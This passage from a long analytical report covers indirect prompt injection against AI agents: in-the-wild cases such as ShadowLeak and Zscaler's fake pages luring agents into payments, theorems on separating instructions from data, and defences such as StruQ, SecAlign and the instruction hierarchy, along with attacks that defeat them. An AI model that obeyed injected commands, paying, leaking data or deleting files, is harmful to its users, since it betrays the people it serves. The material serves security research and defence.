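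ShadowLeak, another demonstration from 2025, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, an email contained a hidden command for the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The agent made this request from the service's own computers, so a company that monitored its employees' browsers and laptops might see nothing unusual. The flaw was reported in June and fixed in early August.

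### What people have posted on the open web

Demonstrations show what an attacker could do, but not how often attacks are attempted. Google (2026) looked for attempts in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. Google's researchers first searched for phrases that often appear in injections. The company's Gemini model then classified each match by purpose, and people checked the results.

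Most of the initial matches were harmless, because research papers and security articles quote the same phrases to explain them. The actual injections included pranks that changed an assistant's tone, requests to add context to summaries, and attempts to promote a business. Some site owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and one sent them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a few attempts to steal data and several sites with commands to delete a user's files.

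Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. Google does not give the underlying counts, so the increase could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The figure measures attempts, whether or not any agent obeyed them. Most authors appeared to be individuals experimenting or playing pranks, and Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers had published.

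The scan also excluded most social media, which Common Crawl leaves out, and its search for known phrases would miss injections with unusual wording. It could not find an attack like EchoLeak, which arrives by email in a private inbox. The 32% increase is therefore good evidence that interest in one visible kind of injection is growing, but it doesn't measure the overall threat well.

In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published a closer look at ten injections on live websites. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes one that gave agents full instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment and another that directed them to a donation link. Less threatening examples included a request for a poem about corn and an instruction for AI summaries to credit the site's author and recommend his consulting services. An attempt to obtain a secret key also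 included the word "flag", the usual prize in hacking competitions, so it may have been part of an exercise.

Sewani writes that every case ends with an action in the real world, but he does not identify any agent that carried one out. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint took similar wording on several sites as a sign of organised tools. Shared wording is weak evidence of organisation, though, because people can copy an injection from a public article.

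### Pages that ask agents to pay

By July 2026, researchers had found pages with a clearer commercial purpose. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a report by the security company Zscaler, describes a fake documentation site for a Python library. Its creators had filled the page with search terms so that agents looking for help would find it. Hidden text told the agents they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key. Zscaler connected the site to ten GitHub repositories, each leading to a similar page.

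This injection differs from the kazoo note because it presents the attacker's task as part of the user's. An agent trying to get code working might have a legitimate reason to buy a licence, so the payment would not look like a change of task. The page also combines a command with false information, which makes it hard to classify under definitions that treat the two separately.

To test the site, Zscaler built an agent with tools for browsing and making payments, set no spending limit and ran it without real money. Four of 26 models made the payment: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler does not say how many attempts it gave each model. The test shows only that the site could get such an agent to pay when it had no spending limit, though Zscaler describes the result as "measurable real-world impact".

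A second site impersonated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text that described it as the official address. When Zscaler also supplied the real site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied. The attacker's text was the same in each case, so whether it worked depended on the rest of the context.

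It is less clear whether anyone has lost money to these pages. The cryptocurrency wallet named on the first site had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the right amount would not prove that an agent had sent it, because the site also asked human visitors to pay. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler's Amit Banker suspects that the attackers kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits, in which case victims may not notice the loss.

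The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), a later AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, claims that the two campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's report does not document any. An alert from the security company Rescana lists a LinkedIn post about another incident. According to the post's title, someone used Morse code to trick AI agents into sending $175,000 in cryptocurrency. That would be far more serious than the $3 licence, but a title alone does not establish what happened.

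Criminal interest appears to be growing. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents. To confirm that an agent had paid because of an injection, investigators would need both the payment record and the agent's logs, which would show whether the attacker's text entered the context before the payment.

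## Can a model be guaranteed to keep instructions and data apart?

An agent that buys a fake licence key has treated text from a web page as an instruction. Databases and processors have long had a similar weakness, and engineers found ways to protect them that don't depend on recognising each attack. Several researchers have tried to prove that no such protection can exist inside a language model, but their proofs rule out less than the papers' titles suggest.

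### How databases and processors do it

SQL injection works when a program pastes a visitor's text between two quotation marks in a database command. Someone searching a library's catalogue by title can type a quotation mark, which ends the title early, and the database treats the rest of the text as part of the command. A parameterised query prevents this. The program first sends the command with a gap where the title belongs, and the database works out the command's structure. The title can then only fill the gap, so the database treats even a complete command to delete the catalogue as a title to search for.

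A buffer overflow attack exploits a program that doesn't check the length of its input. If the program has set aside room for 64 characters, a longer input spills into neighbouring memory, where it can make the processor run the attacker's data as code. Modern processors can block this by refusing to run anything stored in memory marked as non-executable. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, date this protection to 2003 and note that attackers got round it by reusing code already in the program. They estimate that it took about three decades of partial defences to bring buffer overflows under reasonable control.

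A prompt has no equivalent of the gap that a parameterised SQL query leaves for data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that a language model only predicts the next token, whether the preceding text was meant as instructions or data. The role markers that structure a prompt are also tokens, and in Ye and colleagues' tests they affected the internal representation of roles far less than writing style did.

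Another difference is that a database can search for a title without interpreting it, while a model has to interpret an email to summarise it. The model uses the same computation to interpret commands. Users may also want it to follow instructions in the data, as when someone asks an agent to buy everything on the list his sister emailed, so no fixed label marking the email as instructions or data would be right for every request.

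### What officials and experts say about a full fix

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers can normally fix such a program, but he argues that they can only reduce the risk in a language model, and that some systems can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after developers had built unprotected databases into many websites.

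Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gave a similar assessment of the company's browser agent. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and considers it unlikely ever to be fully solved. The company calls deterministic guarantees "challenging" rather than impossible, and expects to lower the risk by finding attacks before outsiders do.

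The security researcher Bruce Schneier has become more certain that a full fix is impossible, but more optimistic about partial ones. In August 2025, he wrote in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) that no agentic system was secure against these attacks. In an essay that Willison quoted that October, Schneier and Barath Raghavan wrote that prompt injection "might be unsolvable" in today's models. They argued that tokens carry no mark of their privileges, so attackers can copy any delimiter and claim any priority. By July 2026, in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) treated it as known that prevention is impossible "in the general case", but added that developers were getting much better at blocking specific cases.

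A reader fairly objected that the paper Schneier had linked was about jailbreaks and didn't prove his claim about injection. The delimiter argument, for example, is weaker than it looks, because providers of hosted products can stop users from forging role markers. The harder problem is that even a genuine marker doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the text after it as data.

### Measuring how well models separate the two

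Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, turned the problem into something researchers can measure. They treat a model as a function *g* with one slot for instructions and another for data. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and a probe *x*, which is a short extra request. The separation score is the average difference between

*g*(*s*, *x* ⊕ *d*) and *g*(*s* ⊕ *x*, *d*)

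where the texts on either side of ⊕ may come in either order. In the first expression the probe is in the data, so the model should only process it. In the second it is in the instructions, so the model should carry it out. A model that simply joined its two slots together would give the same output distribution both times and score zero.

Nobody can compare full output distributions, so the researchers check the output for a word that is very unlikely to appear unless the model has answered a probe, a question placed in either the instructions or the data. In one test, the task is to judge whether a product review is positive or negative, the probe asks what a group of crows is called, and the word is "murder". The practical score takes the probes that the model answers when they are in the instructions, and gives the share of them that it does not answer when they are in the data. If a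 model answers 80 of 100 probes in the instructions, and 60 of those 80 in the data as well, it scores 20/80, or 25%. The researchers call the share answered in the instructions, here 80%, the model's utility.

They ran 9,160 such tests on nine models, with instructions in the system prompt and data in the user message. They then tried to improve the scores by choosing the best of several prompts that told the model what to treat as data, and by fine-tuning (further training) the open models. The table shows results for some of the models. Each cell gives separation first, then utility.

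| Model | No defence | Best prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% / 83.3% | 95.3% / 96.6% | Not tested |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% / 84.8% | 30.8% / 86.2% | 97.0% / 69.2% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% / 86.0% | 49.8% / 74.0% | 98.4% / 51.6% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3% / 83.3% | 62.6% / 59.7% | 93.3% / 16.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% / 36.7% | 92.4% / 15.3% | 95.0% / 30.1% |
| Average of seven open models | 37.5% / 67.8% | 52.6% / 62.3% | 95.5% / 50.0% |

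More capable models were not better at separating instructions from data. GPT-4 scored below GPT-3.5 without a defence, and Llama-3 scored below Llama-2. Zverev and colleagues suggest that stronger models find it easier to do two tasks at once, so they do the assigned task and also answer the stray question in the data.

The high scores after fine-tuning may overstate how well the model separates instructions from data. Fine-tuned Llama-2 answered only 16.5% of the probes even when they were in its instructions. A model that answered each probe at random with probability 16.5%, regardless of where it appeared, would score 83.5%, because most of the probes it answered in the instructions would go unanswered in the data. The training may therefore have taught Llama-2 to ignore extra requests in general, as well as to notice where they came from.

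GPT-4's result with the best prompt is harder to dismiss, because its utility also rose. Zverev and colleagues caution that they used GPT-4 to help write the test, which may have given it an advantage. Even so, GPT-4 answered hundreds of the probes in the data after explicit instructions not to. None of the probes was an attack. The test measures how a model handles stray questions on average, while an attacker would look for wordings that work much better than average.

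All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current products. Zverev and colleagues conjecture that larger models and more data won't solve the problem and that a solution may require a new architecture, but they acknowledge that experiments can't prove existing methods will always fail.

### The inseparability theorem

Pant and colleagues claim to have proved that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible inside a certain class of models. These models process trusted instructions and untrusted text together, with no fixed barrier between them, and use the result to decide whether to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory.

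Part of the argument concerns whether the model's internal vectors reveal who wrote a piece of text. Trusted text produces one distribution of vectors and untrusted text another. The total variation distance between two distributions, TV, is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. When trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even the best possible guess about the source is wrong with probability

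*P* = ½ (1 − TV)

A distance of 0.98 therefore gives an error of 1%. To see why, suppose 98% of trusted vectors fall in a region A that untrusted vectors never enter, 98% of untrusted vectors fall in a region C that trusted vectors never enter, and the remaining 2% of each fall in a shared region B. The best possible guesser is always right in A and C but can do no better than guess at random in B. It therefore misclassifies half of the 2% of vectors in B, which is 1% of all vectors.

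That 1% is an average over ordinary text. An attacker would try to write only text that falls in B, and the coin would let half of it through. The guesser could instead treat everything in B as untrusted, but it would then ignore 2% of genuine instructions.

The formula is standard statistics, and the theorem depends on whether the distance is less than 1. The distance must be less than 1 for the vectors that enter the first layer, because the word "the" has the same embedding whoever wrote it. After that, a token's vector also depends on its position and on the text before it, including the role markers. Pant and colleagues assume that the two distributions overlap for these contextual vectors too. They argue that a model with fully separate vectors couldn't process user input in the same space as instructions. This doesn't follow, because one entry in each vector could record the source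 while the others carried the meaning in the same way for both.

Their measurements don't establish how much trusted and untrusted vectors overlap. They compared vectors from leaked system prompts with vectors from users' messages in Llama 3.1 8B, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It rose from 0.61 before the first layer to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31. But a moderate MMD is compatible with no overlap. Suppose every trusted vector were an even number between 1 and 1,000 and every untrusted one an odd number. Whether a number was even or odd would reveal its source, so the total variation distance would be 1, yet the MMD would be almost 0 because both sets are spread evenly over the same range. The two sets of text also differed in subject and style, so the measured differences may have little to do with who had authority.

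A more serious weakness is the security property itself, which Pant and colleagues call "semantic-faithful control". It requires a model to make the same decisions about refusals, tools and memory when two pieces of untrusted text mean the same thing. Adversarial suffixes violate it, because a meaningless string turns a refusal into compliance. But the property deliberately lets those decisions depend on what the untrusted text means. An agent could obey the kazoo note on the library's noticeboard however it was worded, even in French or Base64, and still satisfy the property, although the prankster would control it completely. A proof that no model can guarantee semantic-faithful control therefore doesn't cover plainly worded injections, which make up most of those found on the web.

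The last step of the argument is also too strong. Training covers only some of the vast number of forms a request can take, so correct behaviour in training can't guarantee correct behaviour everywhere. It doesn't follow that the model must fail on some untested form, as Pant and colleagues conclude. A program that adds two numbers may be right for every pair even if its author tested only a hundred. A model that refused every tool call would also make the same tool decision for every wording, though it would be useless as an agent.

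Training and testing on examples can't guarantee that a model will keep instructions and data apart, because an untested input may behave differently, and published suffixes show that some do. Pant and colleagues exempt from their argument systems with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, systems with fixed limits on which tokens can attend to which, and systems where software outside the model decides whether to allow an action.

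### The defense trilemma

A developer might instead leave the model alone and put a program in front of it that rewrites dangerous prompts. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, call such a program a wrapper and prove that it can't have all of these properties at once:

- **Continuity:** similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation:** safe prompts pass through unchanged.
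- **Completeness:** every prompt that leaves the wrapper is safe.

In the simplest case, each prompt is a number *x* from 0 to 1 that is also its danger score, and a prompt is safe if it scores below 0.5. The wrapper replaces *x* with *D*(*x*). Because it leaves safe prompts unchanged, *D*(0.49) = 0.49, *D*(0.499) = 0.499, and so on. These outputs approach 0.5 as the inputs do, so continuity requires *D*(0.5) = 0.5. The wrapper therefore lets through the prompt 0.5, which is unsafe because its score is not below 0.5.

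The general proof applies the same reasoning to any prompt space that has no gaps. Bhatt and colleagues checked their theory with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The check is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real prompts and wrappers.

On the line, the damage can be tiny. The wrapper *D*(*x*) = min(*x*, 0.5) is continuous, leaves every safe prompt unchanged and never returns anything above 0.5. If real harm begins at 0.6, this wrapper prevents all of it, even though it doesn't meet the definition of completeness. Bhatt and colleagues similarly recommend setting the threshold where behaviour is still benign.

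They also prove a stronger result, that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe. It requires the danger score to rise steeply at the boundary but change only slowly in the direction the wrapper moves prompts. To test it, they scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to prompts that varied in how indirect they were and how much authority they claimed, and arranged the scores on a grid. They then simulated a wrapper that moved each of 82 filled cells almost at right angles to the direction of greater safety. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. This confirms the theorem, but the wrapper was designed to barely improve safety. Another simulated wrapper, which could move a cell up to eight steps across the grid, left none unsafe, but the theorem didn't apply to it because it made abrupt jumps.

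Real prompts are discrete sequences of tokens. Bhatt and colleagues reply that a continuous surface can always be drawn through a finite set of scores, but the extra points on that surface don't correspond to prompts anyone can send.

They also offer a version for finite sets of prompts, and it permits a complete defence. Suppose the wrapper turns an unsafe prompt *u* into a safe prompt *v*. Because it leaves safe prompts unchanged, *u* and *v* both come out as *v*. Bhatt and colleagues describe this as a loss of information, but the lost information is the attack, and a developer who wants to study it can save the original prompt first.

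The theorem also does not apply to a wrapper that is allowed to refuse. On the line, such a wrapper could pass everything below 0.5 and replace everything else with 0, which stands for a refusal. It leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every output safe, so the only condition it fails is continuity. Few developers would object to that, since any filter with a cut-off treats two very similar prompts differently if they fall on either side of it.

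### Judging text by its content

A wrapper that refuses unsafe prompts still has to recognise them, and the trilemma doesn't address how. David Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2024 that no filter can do this perfectly by judging what text means. One reason is that a user and a capable model can communicate in an encoding the filter cannot interpret.

They also pointed out that people can assemble something harmful from harmless parts. Suppose a school lets pupils use a translation tool for single sentences but not for a whole set text. A pupil can submit the text one sentence at a time in separate conversations, then combine the translations. Each exchange complies with the rule. A filter that checked his whole history would detect this, unless he and his friends each submitted some of the sentences.

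The same problem can arise inside an agent. Reading a file and sending a message are both ordinary actions, but together they can leak a secret. This is easier to defend against than the equivalent problem in text, because both actions go through software the defender controls. That software can record that the agent has opened a confidential file and then block messages to outside addresses, without analyzing what the agent wrote.

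### Rare behaviours and a few more sentences

Developers could also try to train the model so that harmful behaviour almost never occurs, whatever the prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that making such behaviour rare isn't enough. They describe a model's text as a mixture of a badly behaved source, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved source, with weight 1 − α, so before any prompt the model behaves like the bad source only a fraction α of the time.

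A prompt changes these weights. If an attacker writes sentences that are more probable under the bad source than under the good one, each sentence raises the odds that the text comes from the bad source, and the model continues the text accordingly. If a sentence multiplies the odds by *e*ᵝ on average, the odds after *t* sentences are about α*e*ᵝᵗ, and the model behaves mostly badly once *t* exceeds ln(1/α)/β.

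Take α as one in a hundred million and β as 5, so that each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148. After three sentences, the bad source has a weight of about 3%. After four it has 83%, and after five it has 99.9%. If training made the behaviour another 10,000 times rarer, the attacker would need fewer than two extra sentences. The formal theorem adds a small margin, with a prompt length of

(1/β) [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

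where ε is how close the model's average behaviour comes to the worst that the theorem guarantees.

Common safeguards increase the length at which the theorem guarantees that an adversarial prompt can succeed, but they don't remove the risk. With a system prompt, the guarantee requires somewhat stronger assumptions, and this length grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt. Sampling many replies and returning the best-behaved one helps even less. With β = 5, choosing the best of 1,000 replies adds only about 1.4 sentences to the guaranteed length.

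Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B Chat. They fine-tuned a copy to express disagreeable attitudes, then used its sentences as prompts and watched the original model's behaviour shift. From the early part of the shift, they estimated that the model would switch to the disagreeable behaviour after about three sentences, which roughly matched the result. A standard safety prompt delayed the switch by about one sentence. Some of the model's replies still resisted the bad behaviour. The fine-tuned copy is also only a stand-in for the bad source, because nobody can extract such a source from a real model.

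Wolf and colleagues also found a possible side effect of safety training. Their estimate of β was about five times higher in the chat model than in the version without that training. Training on human feedback may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger with a few sentences, though they leave this as a conjecture.

The theorem requires more than a non-zero probability of bad behaviour. The bad source must also stay distinguishable from the good one however long the prompt grows, and it must behave badly after every prompt. For example, if a model made a rude remark in 1% of its sentences, at random and regardless of context, no prompt would make rudeness more likely. Real models respond strongly to context, so they are closer to the theorem's assumptions than to this example, but how close probably varies from one behaviour to another.

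The theorem also relies on scoring sentences by their content. It therefore applies to insults and other text that is bad whoever asks for it, but not to the forwarded sales figures, where the harm depends on who asked.

### What a guarantee would have to rest on

None of these results sets a minimum failure rate for a real model. The error in Pant and colleagues' formula could be one in a billion, and the prompt that gets past Bhatt and colleagues' wrapper could be harmless. Wolf and colleagues show that a short prompt can work even when bad behaviour is extremely rare, but only if the model fits the mixture they assume. Developers can therefore keep reducing the success rate of attacks without contradicting these theorems. Schneier cites a recent example, an improvement in Claude's measured resistance.

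Schneier's statement that prevention is known to be impossible in general goes further than these proofs. David C's "may never" is closer to the evidence. The proofs do show that passing a finite set of tests, smoothly rewriting dangerous prompts or merely making a behaviour rare can't provide a perfect guarantee for an ordinary model that processes instructions and data together. A proof about a particular model's weights remains conceivable, but the self-attention bound covers only a single layer and often excludes nothing, which suggests that such a proof is far off.

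Guarantees are much easier to get outside the model. If Mira's calendar accepts new entries only after she confirms them, the agent can't add a kazoo reminder without her approval, however it interprets the text on a noticeboard. If an agent has no way to make payments, a payment is outside its reachable set for every possible control input. Like the gap in a parameterised query, these limits don't depend on recognising an attack. But they don't restrict what the agent writes in its answer, so a prankster who can't change Mira's calendar may still be able to change what the agent tells her about the library.

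## Training models to resist hostile input

Limits outside the model can block a payment but not a misleading answer, so developers also train the model to ignore commands from the wrong source. This training changes how the model responds to an attacker's strings, but the attacker can still write the same ones.

### The instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared language models to a computer that runs every program, including a stranger's, with full administrator rights. To address this, they trained a model at OpenAI to prioritise instructions in the order now in common use: system messages, user messages, the model's own outputs and finally tool results.

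The model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that are aligned with higher-ranked ones. A car dealer's chatbot should answer in Spanish if a customer asks, but it shouldn't sell them a car for a dollar. When instructions conflict, the model should ignore the lower-ranked one if it can still do its job, and otherwise refuse.

The table shows how the researchers turned this policy into training examples.

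| Kind of example | Higher-ranked instruction | Lower-ranked text | Target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Write a poem | Use Spanish; use 20 lines | A 20-line poem in Spanish |
| Conflicting, narrow task | List the main verbs in the text | A command to output only a greeting | The verbs in that command |
| Conflicting, no way to proceed | Help users find hobbies | Always recommend extreme ironing underwater, and insist on expensive equipment from one shop | A refusal |
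| Conflicting, web search | Answer the user's question | A search result asking for a link to some website | The original answer, without the link |

For aligned examples, the researchers had a language model write a request with several parts and split it up. They spread the parts across the ranks and used the answer to the complete request as the target. For conflicting examples, the target was usually the answer the model would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. To get such answers for narrow tasks, they temporarily used a system message to instruct the model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the cases where the injection worked anyway, then trained the model without that message.

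For web searches, the researchers trained a second model to write the injections. They used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward, and rewarded the second model when it confused the model under attack.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the examples and compared it with a version that had similar training without them. Robustness improved by up to 63% in the main tests and by up to 34% against kinds of attack left out of training, including jailbreaks. Describing the ranking in a system message helped much less. They still expected powerful attacks to work.

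*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) refines the ranking by using five levels and taking the severity of each violation into account in training. A hierarchy also depends on the software that labels the text. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) warns that a model trained this way gives more influence to anything with a privileged label, so the training helps the attacker if an application mislabels a web page as privileged.

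### StruQ: separate channels for prompt and data

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) designed *StruQ* to give language models something like a parameterised query. The application passes the prompt and the data separately to a program called the front end, which joins them with reserved marker tokens. The front end deletes any copies of these markers from the data. It repeats the deletion until none are left, because removing one copy can join the text on either side into another.

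The model then has to learn what the markers mean. The researchers started with base models and a standard set of instructions and answers, and left half the examples unchanged. In the other half, wherever an example included data, they added an instruction from a different example to that data. Half of these injections began with a fake answer, to make it look as if the model had finished the first task. Every target answer responded only to the real prompt.

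Training lowers the same kind of loss as a GCG search, but it changes the model's weights instead of the input, and the target is the desired answer *y*ʷ. For an input *x* with its injection, the loss is

*L* = −log *p*(*y*ʷ | *x*)

Chen and colleagues tested the resulting models on 208 examples, counting an attack as successful if it made the model print a chosen word. Handwritten attacks succeeded in up to 96% of cases on the undefended versions of Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, but in at most 2% after StruQ training. Two automated search methods, TAP and GCG, succeeded more often against the trained models. TAP's success rate fell from 97% to 9% on Llama, but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral. GCG still succeeded in 58% of cases on Llama and 56% on Mistral. StruQ training hardly changed the models' scores for general usefulness.

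### SecAlign: training against the wrong answer

StruQ trains the model to produce the desired answer, but not to avoid the one the attacker wants. A long reply can be worded in an enormous number of ways, so making the desired answer more probable may have little effect on the probability of the attacker's. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) therefore pairs each input with both answers and trains the model to prefer the desired one.

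In one example, the prompt asks for a Python function. The data specifies that the function should check whether a number is prime, and ends with an injected question about whether dinosaurs exist. The desired answer *y*ʷ is the function, and the undesired answer *y*ˡ is that dinosaurs are extinct. The original dataset already pairs each instruction with an answer, so nobody has to judge the answers by hand.

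SecAlign uses a method called direct preference optimisation, whose loss is

*L* = −log σ( β log [π(*y*ʷ | *x*) / π₀(*y*ʷ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*ˡ | *x*) / π₀(*y*ˡ | *x*)] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy made before this training. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, set to 0.1. The loss falls when, relative to the frozen copy, the desired answer becomes more probable or the undesired answer becomes less probable.

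At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training leaves the desired answer's probability unchanged and makes the undesired answer 1,000 times less probable, the loss is still 0.41. It reaches 0.01 only when the undesired answer is about 10²⁰ times less probable than before, so training keeps lowering that answer's probability long after it has become rare. In tests on Llama-7B, the average log-probability of the undesired answer fell to about −300 with SecAlign, compared with −140 with StruQ.

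Chen and colleagues' strongest attack on Mistral-7B-Instruct succeeded in 27% of cases when the model was trained with StruQ and 1% when it was trained with SecAlign. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the figures were 45% and 8%. Testing a handful of existing attacks could not establish the researchers' conclusion that SecAlign generalises well to attacks nobody has yet invented.

### What happened when the model became an agent

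In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and found a serious problem. They tested it on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, and on WASP, a set of web-browsing tasks. The table compares the original model, SecAlign and their revised method. In the GCG test, the attacker had one search per example to try to make the model print a chosen word.

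| Measure | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack (97 tasks) | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| WASP tasks completed without an attack (37 tasks) | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| AgentDojo attack success, static attack (949 pairs of tasks) | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| GCG attack success (208 examples) | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo is weaker evidence of resistance to prompt injection than it seems. The agent completed only six of the 97 ordinary tasks, and an agent that returns an empty reply can't carry out an attacker's command either.

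The researchers traced the failures to the training examples. SecAlign always placed the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction in its input. In an agent's context, that instruction may be the user's request. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning instead. With the rest of the method unchanged, this raised the share of completed AgentDojo tasks from 15.5% to 84.5%.

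Meta-SecAlign also takes its desired and undesired answers from the model itself, before defensive training. SecAlign used answers from an older model, which taught the new model an unfamiliar style along with the security policy. On a benchmark of stray instructions in data, attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time after training on the model's own answers and 36.2% after training on GPT-5's, even though GPT-5's answers were good.

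Security training does not normally improve an agent's performance on ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, Llama-3.3 often failed to produce a working tool call or repeated calls in a loop, and Meta-SecAlign reduced these faults for reasons the researchers could not identify. Three other models completed one to two percentage points fewer tasks after the same training. The percentages also make the WASP comparison look more certain than it is, because SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign differ by only five tasks.

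GCG still succeeded in nearly half of the cases, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that prompt injection is not solved.

### Marking the source of every token

A source-marking embedding adds a second vector to each token to record where it came from:

*e* = *E*(token) + *S*(source)

*E* gives the token's usual vector, and *S* gives a learned vector for the source, such as the user or a tool. The word "delete" therefore has a different vector in a web page than in a user's request, before the model does any other processing. Wallace and colleagues suggested specialised embeddings as future work in 2024, and Wu and colleagues developed the idea as Instructional Segment Embedding. Direct comparisons are hard to find. The SecAlign researchers, for example, left the method out of their tests because it had no official implementation.

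Giving each source its own mark can keep the vectors of trusted and untrusted text from overlapping at the first layer, an overlap that Pant and colleagues' argument assumes. But the mark, like a genuine role marker, does not guarantee that the model will treat untrusted text as data. The model still has to learn that from examples. An attacker cannot change the mark, which is part of the imposed state, but can still search for tokens that steer the model despite it.

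### The attackers' reply

In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) attacked StruQ and SecAlign with a new search that exploits the architecture of language models. The attack succeeded in 75% of cases against a Mistral model defended with SecAlign and 57% against a Llama-3 model. SecAlign's developers had reported success rates of 1% on their Mistral model and 8% on their Llama-3 model for the strongest attack they tried.

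The attackers lengthened the control input from *k* = 20 tokens to 25, and then up to 35. Their success rate generally rose with *k*, and GCG also improved with more tokens. The low rates in the original tests had therefore come largely from the limits of the search and its small budget, and many of the target outputs were still reachable.

Pandya and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the model's weights and knows the whole context, which they admit is often unrealistic. OpenAI keeps the implementation of its instruction hierarchy private, so they did not attack it. The results are better evidence of what training can guarantee than of the risk from a stranger who posts a comment on a web page.

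### Training as a game between attacker and defender

A developer can respond by adding the new attacks to the training examples. This is called adversarial training, and the SecAlign paper gives its standard formula, which in simplified form is

min over θ of the average over tasks of [ max over *a* in *A* of *L*(θ, *a*) ]

The attacker searches the set *A* of strings they can write for the string *a* that gives the largest loss. The developer adjusts the model's weights θ to make that largest loss as small as possible. Doing this exactly would require finding the worst string for every task and repeating the search each time the weights changed. GCG needed more than half an hour for a single example, so SecAlign used simple prewritten injections instead.

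Suppose one wording of an injection works 40% of the time and another works 10%. Training on the first may cut its success rate to 1%, but the attacker can switch to the second and still succeed 10% of the time. If the developer trains on the second too, the attacker has to find a third. The search takes more effort each round, but the developer never learns whether other wordings still work.

Training makes steering inputs rarer and harder to find, but it doesn't prove that none exist. If 10²⁰ ten-token strings made an agent upload a file, as in the sampling example, and training made such strings a trillion times rarer, 10⁸ of them would remain, so the upload would still be in the reachable set.

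*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's own work on this problem. The Meta-SecAlign researchers cite it, along with OpenAI's hierarchy, for the approach of giving tool results a lower priority. In their own test, AgentDojo's static attack succeeded 27.9% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.3% of the time against the later Gemini 3 Pro. Training may explain only part of that difference, because the two models differ in many other ways and Google's service may include defences outside the model.

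### GPT-Red: a model trained to attack

OpenAI has since automated both sides of the game. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacking model and several defending models together, a method known as self-play. Each round works as follows:

1. The software picks a task, a defending model, a harmful goal and a place where the attacker may write, such as an email or a search result.
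2. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises the text.
3. Automatic checks reject the final version if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker could not reach.
4. The defender continues its task with the injection in place.
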